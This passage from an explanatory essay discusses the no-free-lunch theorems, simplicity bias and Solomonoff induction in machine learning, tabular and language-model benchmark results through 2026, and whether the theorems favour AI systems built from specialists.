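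The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples, and if every candidate is bad, cross-validation only finds the least bad one. Someone still has to justify the list of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer to do this locally, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that every inference needs. Someone who ignores the colour of oatmeal can defend that choice by pointing to the kitchen light. That defence will rest on earlier experience, which had its own assumptions, and those need justifying too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this does not solve Hume's problem, but they think it places the problem outside machine learning, because the chain of justifications soon reaches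 assumptions that no learning algorithm produced.

Their local account fits methods whose users choose a narrow hypothesis class for each problem. They acknowledge that it fits modern neural networks less well, because the method is hard to separate from the class. A large network can represent an enormous range of rules, including ones that fit random labels, and nobody narrows that range by hand for each new task. The account therefore doesn't explain why one type of network does well on so many tasks.

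### Are real problems compressible?

Goldblum and colleagues propose that real problems are alike in being simple, and that neural networks tend to produce simple answers. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this measure with two strings of a million digits. A short program can print a million ones, but a record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long.

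Nearly all strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in 512 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string. A uniform average over all labellings therefore consists almost entirely of labellings with no pattern to find. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If a large enough dataset has randomly chosen labels, then with high probability no model of limited size does appreciably better than guessing, even on the labels it was trained on.

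One way to show that real labels differ from random ones is to compress them with a trained model. If the model assigns a probability to each possible label, a technique called arithmetic coding can store the correct label in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model chooses between two labels, always gives its prediction a probability of 0.9, and is right 90% of the time. It needs about 0.47 bits per label, so 10,000 labels take up about 4,700 bits instead of 10,000. A fair comparison also counts the size of the compressed model and the decoding program.

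Even with these additions, Goldblum and colleagues could use small networks to compress the labels to well below their original size for most of the tabular (spreadsheet-like) datasets they tried. Networks designed for images did the same for the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures. These results rule out, with very high confidence, that the labels were random. They don't show how common such patterns are among all the questions one could ask about the world, because people had already chosen these datasets as prediction tasks. Compression can also show only that data are simple, not that they are complex, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found.

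A second experiment tested whether a network's bias towards simplicity is useful outside the field the network was designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a picture in which each pixel stood for one column, and trained a small convolutional network on the pictures. Convolutional networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but in these pictures the closeness of two pixels meant nothing.

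The networks still predicted well. To explain this, the researchers used a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for a model that compresses to K bits and has n training examples:

error on new cases ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a model compresses to 1,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 examples, its error on new cases is within about 0.06 of its training error, with 99% confidence. For the networks trained on tables, this kind of bound was close to the measured error. The bound depends only on the training error and on how far the model compresses, so a preference for simple rules seems to account for most of the networks' success, even when a network's specialised bias is wrong for the data.

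### Do language models prefer simple sequences?

For language models, Goldblum and colleagues needed to calculate complexity exactly, so they used a language of small formulas built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and a position i. For instance, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that generates it.

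Several versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned the sequences probabilities that fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than the much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human text, which might have given it the bias towards simple sequences. The researchers therefore also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, with random parameters. They had it generate sequences of ten symbols, each either 0 or 1, and measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained versions had an even stronger bias. In a further test, with 100,000 sequences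 of 100 symbols from each source, both kinds of network also produced simpler sequences, on average, than random choice did.

Both models are several generations old, so the figures for the trained versions are weak evidence about current systems. The result for untrained networks may be more relevant to current systems, because it comes from the transformer design, which is still widely used. However, a tendency to repeat a short block is a very limited kind of simplicity. The formulas used with GPT-3 are more varied, but they too cover only a small part of what a program can do.

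Goldblum and colleagues also question the usual advice to choose a small network when data are scarce and a large one when they are plentiful. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2015, did better on the small CIFAR image collections, while a larger transformer from 2020 did better on the much larger ImageNet. The researchers took a weighted average of the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. This combination did well on both small and large collections, so nobody had to choose between the networks by hand. They conclude from such results that a learner should be able to represent many rules but prefer simple ones. They don't consider transformers a perfect example of such a learner, because a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many algorithms that are short to write down but take long to run.

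### A prior that favours short programs

The GPT-3 results resemble a proposal Ray Solomonoff made in 1964, which was to weight every possible sequence by the probability that a computer prints it when running a random program. If coin tosses determine each bit of the program, a particular program of L bits has probability 2⁻ᴸ, so sequences that a short program can print have much greater weight than those that need a long one. Solomonoff induction uses these weights as prior probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule as data arrive.

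Lattimore and Hutter replaced the uniform weights in the no-free-lunch theorem with such weights and found that algorithms no longer all have the same average error. Suppose a fixed number of inputs remain unseen, while the total number of inputs is very large. The labelling "always tasty" has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are. But the weight of any labelling that marks every seen input "tasty" and some unseen input "not tasty" shrinks towards zero as the total grows. An algorithm can therefore gain by predicting "tasty" whenever every bowl so far was tasty, and in all other cases it can do at least as well as chance. Its average error is then below 1/2, though perhaps only just, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

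They have a stronger result for an algorithm that returns the simplest labelling consistent with the training data. If the training inputs are a small, random share of a set that is itself easy to describe, the algorithm's error is at most about twice the complexity of the true labelling, in bits, divided by the number of training examples. For a true labelling that takes 1,000 bits to describe and 100,000 examples, this limit is about 2%, ignoring constants of a few hundred bits.

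The random choice of examples is essential. Take the sixteen strings of four binary digits, label each with its first digit, and train the algorithm on the first eight in numerical order. All eight have the label 0, so the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong for every one of the other eight. (With so few strings the outcome depends on the programming language, but the same thing happens with thousands.)

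Wolpert objects that this work doesn't refute the no-free-lunch theorems, because it assumes a particular prior and shows that algorithms perform differently under it, which the theorems allow. Lattimore and Hutter agree that their prior is a bias, but they defend it as universal because it favours structure without favouring any one kind.

### Can past success justify a preference for simplicity?

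Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept the preference for short programs but want a reason for it. In their first example, the inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round after 18, as hours do on a clock. The labels are known for only three inputs, 4, 8 and 11, and each label equals its input. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these labels, and each of the 19 possible labels for the input 0 is given by exactly one nineteenth of them.

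Most people would guess f(x) = x, and so predict 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits equally well, and predicts 9. The standard advice from learning theory is to choose from a small hypothesis class, because a model from a small class is unlikely to do much worse on new cases than on the training data. The first function belongs to the class of straight lines, ax + b, and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Both classes have 19² = 361 members. The second class looks contrived, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built it from the data. But if the second function is the true one, their class works well and the straight lines fail. The standard advice is therefore not enough to identify which small class contains the true function.

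Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, without a further assumption, the past success of straight lines and other simple rules is no reason to expect them to work on a new problem. For example, if taste follows different rules in different kitchens, someone might try all eight kinds of oatmeal in each of 100 kitchens. There are 256 possible labellings for the next kitchen. With the kitchen's number as the input and its entire labelling as the label, this is an ordinary learning problem with 256 labels. The counting argument therefore applies, and each labelling is correct for the next kitchen in the same number of the remaining possibilities, so the results from the first 100 kitchens provide no information about it.

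Wolpert tells a similar story about two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's have usually beaten Professor Jones's, but there are as many possible universes in which this reverses from now on as universes in which it continues. (He declines to discuss what this means for tenure.)

Evolution doesn't solve this problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of the functions on 19 numbers. Each day a new number appears, and only the creatures whose function returns it survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has been right three times, but if all the functions were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will get the fourth number right, which is no better than chance. Selection removes the creatures that were wrong, but it can't make the survivors better than chance on new cases unless some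 functions were more common than others at the start.

This is also their main criticism of Goldblum and colleagues. They accept that real data and neural networks both favour low complexity, but ask what the complexity is relative to and why favouring it should keep working. The same counting argument applies to any appeal to its past success. The experiments can still explain why neural networks have succeeded on the problems people have given them, but can't show, without a further assumption, that the match between networks and data will hold for new problems.

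### The best predictor within reach

Ebtekar and colleagues argue instead that we should prefer methods that are accessible to us. It doesn't matter if our predictions are worse than those of a program that contains next year's sports results, because nobody can write that program today. Accessibility depends on what one already has. Someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the whole text by its title, but someone without a copy would need the text itself. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner can look up, including software, datasets and websites, its information vantage point. Their version of Solomonoff induction favours programs that are short given access to all of this.

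Performance here means log loss. A predictor gives a probability to each possible next bit, and loses log₂(1/p) bits when it gave probability p to the bit that occurs. Solomonoff induction amounts to a weighted average of all the predictors that a program can express. If one predictor has weight w, the average gives any data at least w times the probability that this predictor does, so the average's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits greater than the predictor's. For a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits, however long the data are.

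Ebtekar and colleagues sharpen this into a bound that refers to information:

loss of Solomonoff induction − loss of a rival ≤ I(rival : data) + a constant

The term I(rival : data) measures how much information the rival's code contains about the data, beyond what is available from the vantage point. It is calculated from how much easier the data are to describe for someone who can also read the code. It can be proved that no short program can create such information, even with access to random numbers. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its code already contained part of the answer. The older bound depended on the length of the rival's code, so it was useless against a program with an endless supply of random digits. The new bound stays small against such a program because random digits contain no information about the data.

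As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, the bound does not guarantee accurate predictions. If the data are coin tosses, Solomonoff induction predicts badly, and so does every other available method. The justification resembles that for cross-validation, which is expected to do nearly as well as the best candidate on a list. For Solomonoff induction, the list contains every predictor that a program can express.

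### Objections to Solomonoff induction

Whether a program is short depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount, so mathematicians often ignore the difference. With limited data, however, the difference can determine which strings count as simple. Given any probability distribution, one can design a code that gives the most probable strings the shortest descriptions, so any preference can be presented as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues concede this and respond by counting every language the learner has access to as part of its vantage point.

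That makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why the resources a learner has should suit the problems it will meet. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that, for the first living things, random chemistry produces functions with simple circuits more often than other functions. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the physical world, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that some claim of this kind is necessary.

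A second objection is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a related argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so some other computable method predicts it perfectly. Yet the original predictor loses at least one bit at every step. So no computable predictor can eventually pick up every computable pattern.

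Belot found that no computable method is best, so any practical version of Solomonoff induction can always be improved. This finding doesn't use the uniform distribution, so one can't dismiss it by rejecting that distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that Belot's results also conflict with Wolpert's claim that all algorithms are equivalent.

Practical systems may still resemble Solomonoff induction closely enough to benefit from a similar bias. In an experiment described by Ebtekar and colleagues, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the output of random programs, and it learned to predict new sequences well. The training data can't fully explain this result, because no set of data determines how the network behaves on unseen inputs. The network must also have had a bias before training, as the untrained copies of GPT-2 did.

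Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved one way such a bias can arise. In a wide network, an unusually large share of the parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search for settings that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these simpler functions. Nobody has yet shown that the same holds for short programs in general, or what it implies for the training methods engineers use.

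## Does any single algorithm or model come out on top in practice?

No algorithm is best over all conceivable problems, but one could still be best on nearly all the problems people care about, especially if those problems share a simple structure. Researchers can check this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which they run many methods and compare the scores. Tabular data has the longest benchmark record, because dozens of very different algorithms can learn from a table.

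### Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks

Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, tested 179 classifiers (algorithms that learn to predict a category) on 121 public datasets. They expressed each classifier's accuracy as a percentage of the maximum accuracy for each dataset. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, came first with 94.1%. A support vector machine, which separates categories by the widest possible gap, reached 92.3%. The difference was not statistically significant.

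The study still called random forests "clearly the best family of classifier". Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) disputed this in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, pointing out that the study had no held-out test set, meaning data not used to choose a classifier's settings. Without one, a classifier can score well because it was tuned to the same cases used to test it. The study also excluded trials that ended in an error, so a classifier's average could leave out datasets on which it had failed to run.

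Later studies mostly compared neural networks with gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn et al., 2022) found that the trees performed better on typical tabular data. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh et al., 2023) argued that this comparison was overemphasised, because on many datasets the two performed about equally well or light tuning of the trees mattered more than the choice between them.

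According to *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the first study used 47 datasets and up to 400 combinations of settings per method, while the second used 196 datasets and up to 30 combinations. When Erickson and colleagues checked the datasets by hand, only 12 of the 47 and 13 of the 196 met their criteria. Some criteria, such as a minimum of 500 training rows, only set the scope of their own benchmark. Others excluded datasets for quality reasons, because they were duplicates, had no real prediction task, or had been prepared in a way that leaked the answers. Erickson and colleagues also found that different benchmarks had used the same name for datasets with different columns, or even different labels to predict.

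### Who leads on tables now?

TabArena, the benchmark that came out of this review, keeps 51 of the 1,053 datasets that Erickson and colleagues examined. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) divides them into 30 tasks with two categories, 8 with more than two, and 13 that require predicting a number. For two categories, the metric is ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For more than two it is log loss, and for numbers it is the square root of the average squared error.

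Most methods get one default configuration and 200 random ones, with up to an hour for each configuration on each training set. Cross-validation within the training data selects the best configuration without using the test data, which avoids the problem that Wainberg and colleagues found. A "tuned and ensembled" version combines several configurations instead of keeping only the best.

The ranking uses Elo, the chess rating system, which compares methods in pairs. A method rated 400 points above another should win ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. In the first results, from 2025, the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees after tuning and ensembling, and pretrained models did best on small datasets.

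Pretrained models have since moved to the top of the rankings. The best known are the TabPFN models from the company Prior Labs, which are neural networks trained in advance on artificial tables. Given a new table, a TabPFN model uses the labelled rows to predict the missing labels directly, usually without tuning. It is in effect a learning algorithm produced by another learning algorithm, and much of its inductive bias comes from the artificial tables.

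In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that its "Thinking" version, which spends extra computation on each table, was over 200 Elo points ahead of every model outside the TabPFN family. Google released a rival, TabFM, the next month. By September, TabFM was rated 1780 and TabPFN-3-Thinking 1748.

The newest figures come from *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table shows the average gain from replacing a method with the best one for each dataset.

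| Method | Elo | Datasets won, of 51 | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 13.6 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 3.3 | 7.0% |
| TabFM+ | 1823 | 8.4 | 5.8% |
| TabFM | 1780 | 8.0 | 6.1% |
| RealMLP (neural network, tuned and ensembled) | 1474 | 0.2 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned and ensembled) | 1404 | 0.0 | 16.4% |

TabPFN-3.5-Thinking ranks first, but it is the best method on only 27% of the datasets. When Jäger and colleagues compared methods on each split of the data into training and test rows, it beat TabFM+ 57% of the time and RealMLP, the strongest conventional method, 96% of the time. The uncertainty ranges of the Elo ratings for TabPFN-3.5-Thinking and TabFM+ overlap. RealMLP also took about 2,950 seconds to train per 1,000 rows, including tuning, compared with two seconds for TabPFN-3.5-Thinking. A random forest with default settings is 910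 Elo points behind TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, which should therefore beat it more than 99% of the time.

These are the developer's own figures. Five of the seven researchers who wrote the TabArena paper are now contributors to TabPFN-3.5, as is Grinsztajn. The benchmark's code and results are public, which makes the claims easier to check. But the Thinking version is available only as an online service, so outsiders can test its predictions but can't examine how it produces them.

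### How can a method rank first and still lose on most datasets?

Suppose four methods compete on three datasets, with these results:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 4th |
| Dataset 2 | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Dataset 3 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Average rank | 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Datasets won | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Method A has the best average rank but is not the best on any single dataset. It beats each of the other methods on two of the three datasets, so a rating based on pairwise comparisons, such as Elo, would also put it first. A is probably the right choice for someone who needs one method for all three datasets, but someone who can find out in advance which method suits each dataset has no reason to use it.

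The ordinary version of TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM+ show the same pattern. TabPFN-3.5 has the higher Elo rating, but TabFM+ wins on more than twice as many datasets. Part of the reason may be that TabPFN-3.5 often finishes just behind its Thinking version, since entering similar methods separately divides the wins among them.

With 27% of the wins, the leader is still well ahead of the average entry. If all 89 entries in the ranking were equally good, each would win an average of 0.57 datasets, and the leader won 13.6. However, the methods listed in the full table account for only about 41 of the 51 wins, so about ten datasets went to entries that Jäger and colleagues did not list.

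The figures for possible gain compare each method with whichever one scored best on the test data. The best of 89 scores is partly luck, so a person choosing a method beforehand could not expect to gain as much. The measure also exaggerates tiny differences on easy problems. Switching from a model that ranks 0.3% of pairs wrongly to one that ranks 0.2% wrongly removes a third of the errors, although few users would notice. Jäger and colleagues attribute most of the gap between TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM+ on this measure to two such datasets, one about contaminants in hazelnut spread and the other about bankruptcies of Polish companies.

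### Does the leader stay ahead on other kinds of table?

Dataset size strongly affects which model wins, even within TabArena. On the 15 largest datasets, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking wins 8.3, or 55%. On the 36 smaller ones it wins 5.3, or 15%, which is fewer than either TabFM or TabFM+. TabPFN-3.5-Thinking still has the highest Elo in both groups.

TabArena also includes only datasets for which a random split into training and test rows makes sense. That excludes many practical problems, such as making predictions for one hospital with a model trained on other hospitals' patients, or predicting a shop's sales next year from last year's. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes such cases among its 142 datasets. The TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first overall, but conventional neural networks, tuned and ensembled, still do best on data from new groups or later periods and on very large tables. When Jäger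 and colleagues left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on new groups and later periods.

Small decisions by the evaluators can change this ranking. BeyondArena normally removes the column that identifies the group, such as the hospital. When Jäger and colleagues gave that column to TabPFN-3.5 on some of the datasets, the model rose from ninth to fourth place on grouped data. They reasonably argue that this is fair because the tuned methods already use the groups to select their settings.

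Forecasting is even harder for a general tabular model. TabPFN-3.5 ranked sixth of 29 methods on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, and the five above it were all built for time series. It still did better than an earlier TabPFN version that Prior Labs had trained specifically for forecasting.

### Does one language model lead on everything?

A large language model can attempt almost any task described in words, so its developer usually publishes a table of results on many benchmarks. OpenAI published one with *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of a new flagship model. The figures below compare Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The second and third rows appear in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra*, and the others in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

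| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (difficult academic questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Scientific work in a command-line terminal | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Reconstruction of 3D models | 95.9% | 84.3% |
| Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Neither model leads on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, two older Anthropic models also beat Astra, scoring 63.8% and 63.6%. On the Coding Agent Index, Claude Fable 5 scored 68.1, slightly more than its successor. Developers have a reason to choose benchmarks on which their model does well, so the losses in OpenAI's own table are better evidence than the wins.

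The overall winner depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. Across the first two rows alone, Astra averages 60.9% and Fable 5.1 averages 58.8% with equal weights. If Humanity's Last Exam counts for three quarters of the total, Fable 5.1 leads by 61.9% to about 59.1%. Fable 5.1 overtakes Astra when the exam's weight passes about 61%.

Published indexes involve the same kind of choice. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The new version dropped three evaluations, added two and revised three. With these changes, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download now or will be able to later) grew from 3 points to 12.

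By November 2026 all three leading companies had newer models, but the pattern was the same. Anthropic's own table for Claude Fable 5.2 showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reports that Google's comparison showed Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests but behind on two.

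Different rankings also had different leaders that month. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, even though it found the model bad at software engineering.

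Some of these leads depend on how much computation a model may use, much as the tabular results depend on tuning. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, it ties with its main rivals at 62. He adds that in OpenAI's charts the GPT-6.2 models usually reach a given score at a much lower price. Scores can also depend on the whole system, including the software around the model. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on one benchmark went from 63% to 99% with a different adapter, the program that connects the model to the test.

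The overall lead also changes quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the longest lead, about a year from its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since another model overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead lasted just over three months.

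This count is weak evidence that different models suit different tasks, because the lead would change just as often if every new model were a little better than all earlier ones at everything. The comparisons on separate benchmarks are more relevant, because they show that models released within weeks of each other have different strengths.

### What do these results have to do with the theorems?

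Winning a benchmark is very little evidence against the no-free-lunch theorems, because benchmarks contain so few of the problems that the theorems cover. A table with 20 yes-or-no columns has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible rows, and the number of ways to label those rows with two categories has 315,653 digits. A method could win on all 51 datasets in the TabArena benchmark and still tie with every other method on average over all possible labellings, because the benchmark leaves out nearly all of them.

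The 51 datasets are not a random sample either. People had already chosen them as prediction tasks, as they had the datasets that Goldblum and colleagues compressed. Erickson and colleagues then discarded every dataset without a real prediction task. The results therefore can't refute the theorems.

Ties on a benchmark can't confirm the no-free-lunch theorems either. Algorithms tie at the level of chance when their results are averaged uniformly over all possible problems, but the best methods nearly tie on the Polish bankruptcy data because they all get almost every case right.

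A benchmark can show which methods do well on problems like those in it. Someone with an ordinary table of a few thousand rows has good reason to try a pretrained model first, though the reason is weaker if the new cases come from another hospital or a later year, as BeyondArena shows. One method beat a well-tuned rival in 96% of comparisons, which contradicts a popular reading of the theorems, that no method is generally better than another in practice. No language model led on every benchmark in 2026, but nothing in the theorems would prevent a later model from doing so.

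## Do the theorems imply that AI systems should be built from specialists?

When all possible problems have equal weight, no learning algorithm does better on average than another. Supporters of specialists often argue from this that a system with several specialists should do better than any single algorithm. They reason that every problem has some algorithm that suits it, that different problems suit different algorithms, and that such a system can use whichever specialist suits the problem at hand.

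Every problem has a suitable algorithm, but this is nearly trivial, because that algorithm may simply output the right answer without looking at the data. The argument fails where it assumes that the system can use the right specialist. A router, a vote or some other rule has to make the choice using only the training data and the new input. Together, the specialists and the rule take training data and return a model, so they are themselves a learning algorithm. The theorems therefore apply to the whole system exactly as they apply to each specialist, and if all algorithms tie, the system ties with them.

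### A router for oatmeal

In the oatmeal example, someone has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl, all except the two that are hot and bright. Suppose one specialist predicts "tasty when hot" and the other "tasty when hot and dull". A router sends reeking bowls to the first specialist and all other bowls to the second. The combined system fits the six training bowls because both specialists do. Of the two untried bowls, it predicts that the reeking one is tasty and the other is not.

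| Truth about the two hot, bright bowls | "Tasty when hot" | "Tasty when hot and dull" | Both, with a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the reeking one tasty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the other one tasty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither tasty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The router changes which problems the system does well on, but not its average error. With the earlier weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the routed system has an expected error of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for "tasty when hot" alone. If the second row has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the routed system's expected error is 0.2 and each specialist's is 0.5. Routing by smell is an inductive bias like any other, and it helps if smell matters among bright bowls.

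The specialists disagree about both bowls, so one of them is right about each, and a router that always chose that one would make no errors. But that router would itself have to predict correctly which bowls are tasty, so the specialists would be unnecessary.

The result also holds when specialists have different tasks, as they usually do, instead of making competing predictions about the same one. Suppose there are also eight kinds of soup, of which someone has tried six. If we treat the name of the dish as another feature, there are sixteen kinds of bowl, four of them unseen, and 2⁴ = 16 labellings that fit the data. Any prediction about an unseen bowl is right in eight of these labellings, so one model for both dishes has the same average error, 1/2, as a separate model for each.

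A June 2026 preprint by Aksu states the general point as a corollary called "no universal decomposition". The preprint is about systems that combine unreliable solvers by running them in sequence, letting them vote, having one check another's answers, or splitting a problem into smaller ones that the same methods can solve. According to the corollary, every such system has the same expected reliability as its component solvers when averaged uniformly over all families of problems with the same possible answers.

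This single-author preprint contains only a short sketch of the proof. But the earlier counting argument proves the simplest case, because it holds regardless of how a system arrives at its answers.

Outside the uniform average, combining components can help a great deal. Suppose a solver is right 55% of the time, and a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. By Aksu's formula, 83% of the accepted answers are right. The improvement comes from the checker's information about which answers are right. Under the uniform average, a checker without that information accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the improvement disappears.

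The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer either specialists or a general model. If all problems count equally, every design performs equally well on average. Otherwise, a design does well when its division of labour suits the problems, and the theorems don't show which division that is. They also don't link the number of algorithms to the number of models. An engineer can use a single learning algorithm to train a hundred specialists, or to train one general model on a hundred tasks.

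### The argument from finite capacity

Goldfeder and colleagues first use their energy argument against definitions of general intelligence that cover everything computable, because a finite energy supply divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each.

For more realistic lists of tasks, they argue that a system can usually improve more by concentrating on one narrow task than by also devoting capacity and computation to unrelated ones. They cite negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another. This can happen because the tasks compete for the model's limited capacity, or because training on one changes the model's parameters in ways that harm the other. They also cite AlphaFold, whose developers designed and trained it specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. Biology has similar trade-offs, in that a generalist organism has traits that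 suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them.

This argument concerns particular tasks with patterns that a system could learn given enough resources. It is separate from Wolpert's argument, in which algorithms would perform equally well on average even with unlimited energy.

The earlier bound for empirical risk minimisation gives a rough idea of how much dividing resources can reduce accuracy. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.019 above the best rule's error. If ten unrelated tasks share those examples equally, each gets 1,000, and the margin grows to about 0.059.

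But a system of ten specialists that must do all ten tasks has to divide the budget too, so each specialist also gets 1,000 examples. The energy argument is a reason to attempt fewer tasks, not to prefer ten specialists to one general model that does the same ten. The stronger argument for separate models is that they avoid negative transfer, because training one doesn't change the others' parameters.

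Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finding a good plan in an arbitrary environment can require an impractical amount of computation, while a specialist can use the structure of the one environment it was built for. This supports restricting the range of problems a system handles, though a general model could use the same structure if it recognised the environment.

### What if the tasks help one another?

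Energy spent on one task can't be used for another, but a model can learn about several tasks from the same example. If all ten tasks in the earlier calculation have the same best rule, a learning algorithm can pool the 10,000 examples and bring the margin back to 0.019 on every task. If five tasks instead have exactly the opposite labels from the other five, a single rule that doesn't take the task into account will be wrong half the time on average. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure. Whether their argument holds for a given list of tasks therefore depends on how the tasks are related.

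A learning algorithm might discover these relationships from the data, but *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) proves a limit on this. In the paper's setting, many sources each supply a dataset, and the same rule is best for all of them, but some sources are much more informative than others. The algorithm isn't told which ones are more informative.

One of their preliminary results shows the difficulty. Suppose there are 100 million datasets, each with 1,000 labels for the same kind of bowl. In one dataset the labels are right about 55% of the time, and in all the others they are coin tosses. Someone who knows which dataset is informative can choose its majority label and have at most a 10% chance of being wrong. Without that knowledge, every method has at least a 14% chance of being wrong. The informative dataset is hard to find because more than 100,000 of the others will,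 by chance, favour the wrong label just as strongly.

Hanneke and Xu's main theorem concerns problems with less extreme noise. An earlier theorem by Hanneke and Kpotufe (2022) applied only if each dataset had fewer than 2/β − 1 examples, where β is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the noise is easier to deal with. For β = 1/2, that means fewer than three examples. Hanneke and Xu removed this restriction, so the limit can hold for datasets of any size.

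However, their proof requires an enormous number of datasets. For β = 1/2, it needs at least nⁿ datasets of n examples each, or ten billion datasets if each has ten examples. Hanneke and Xu leave open whether an algorithm could overcome the limit with fewer datasets. They also construct a different problem for each dataset size, making the signal weaker as the number of examples grows, so more data can still help on any fixed problem.

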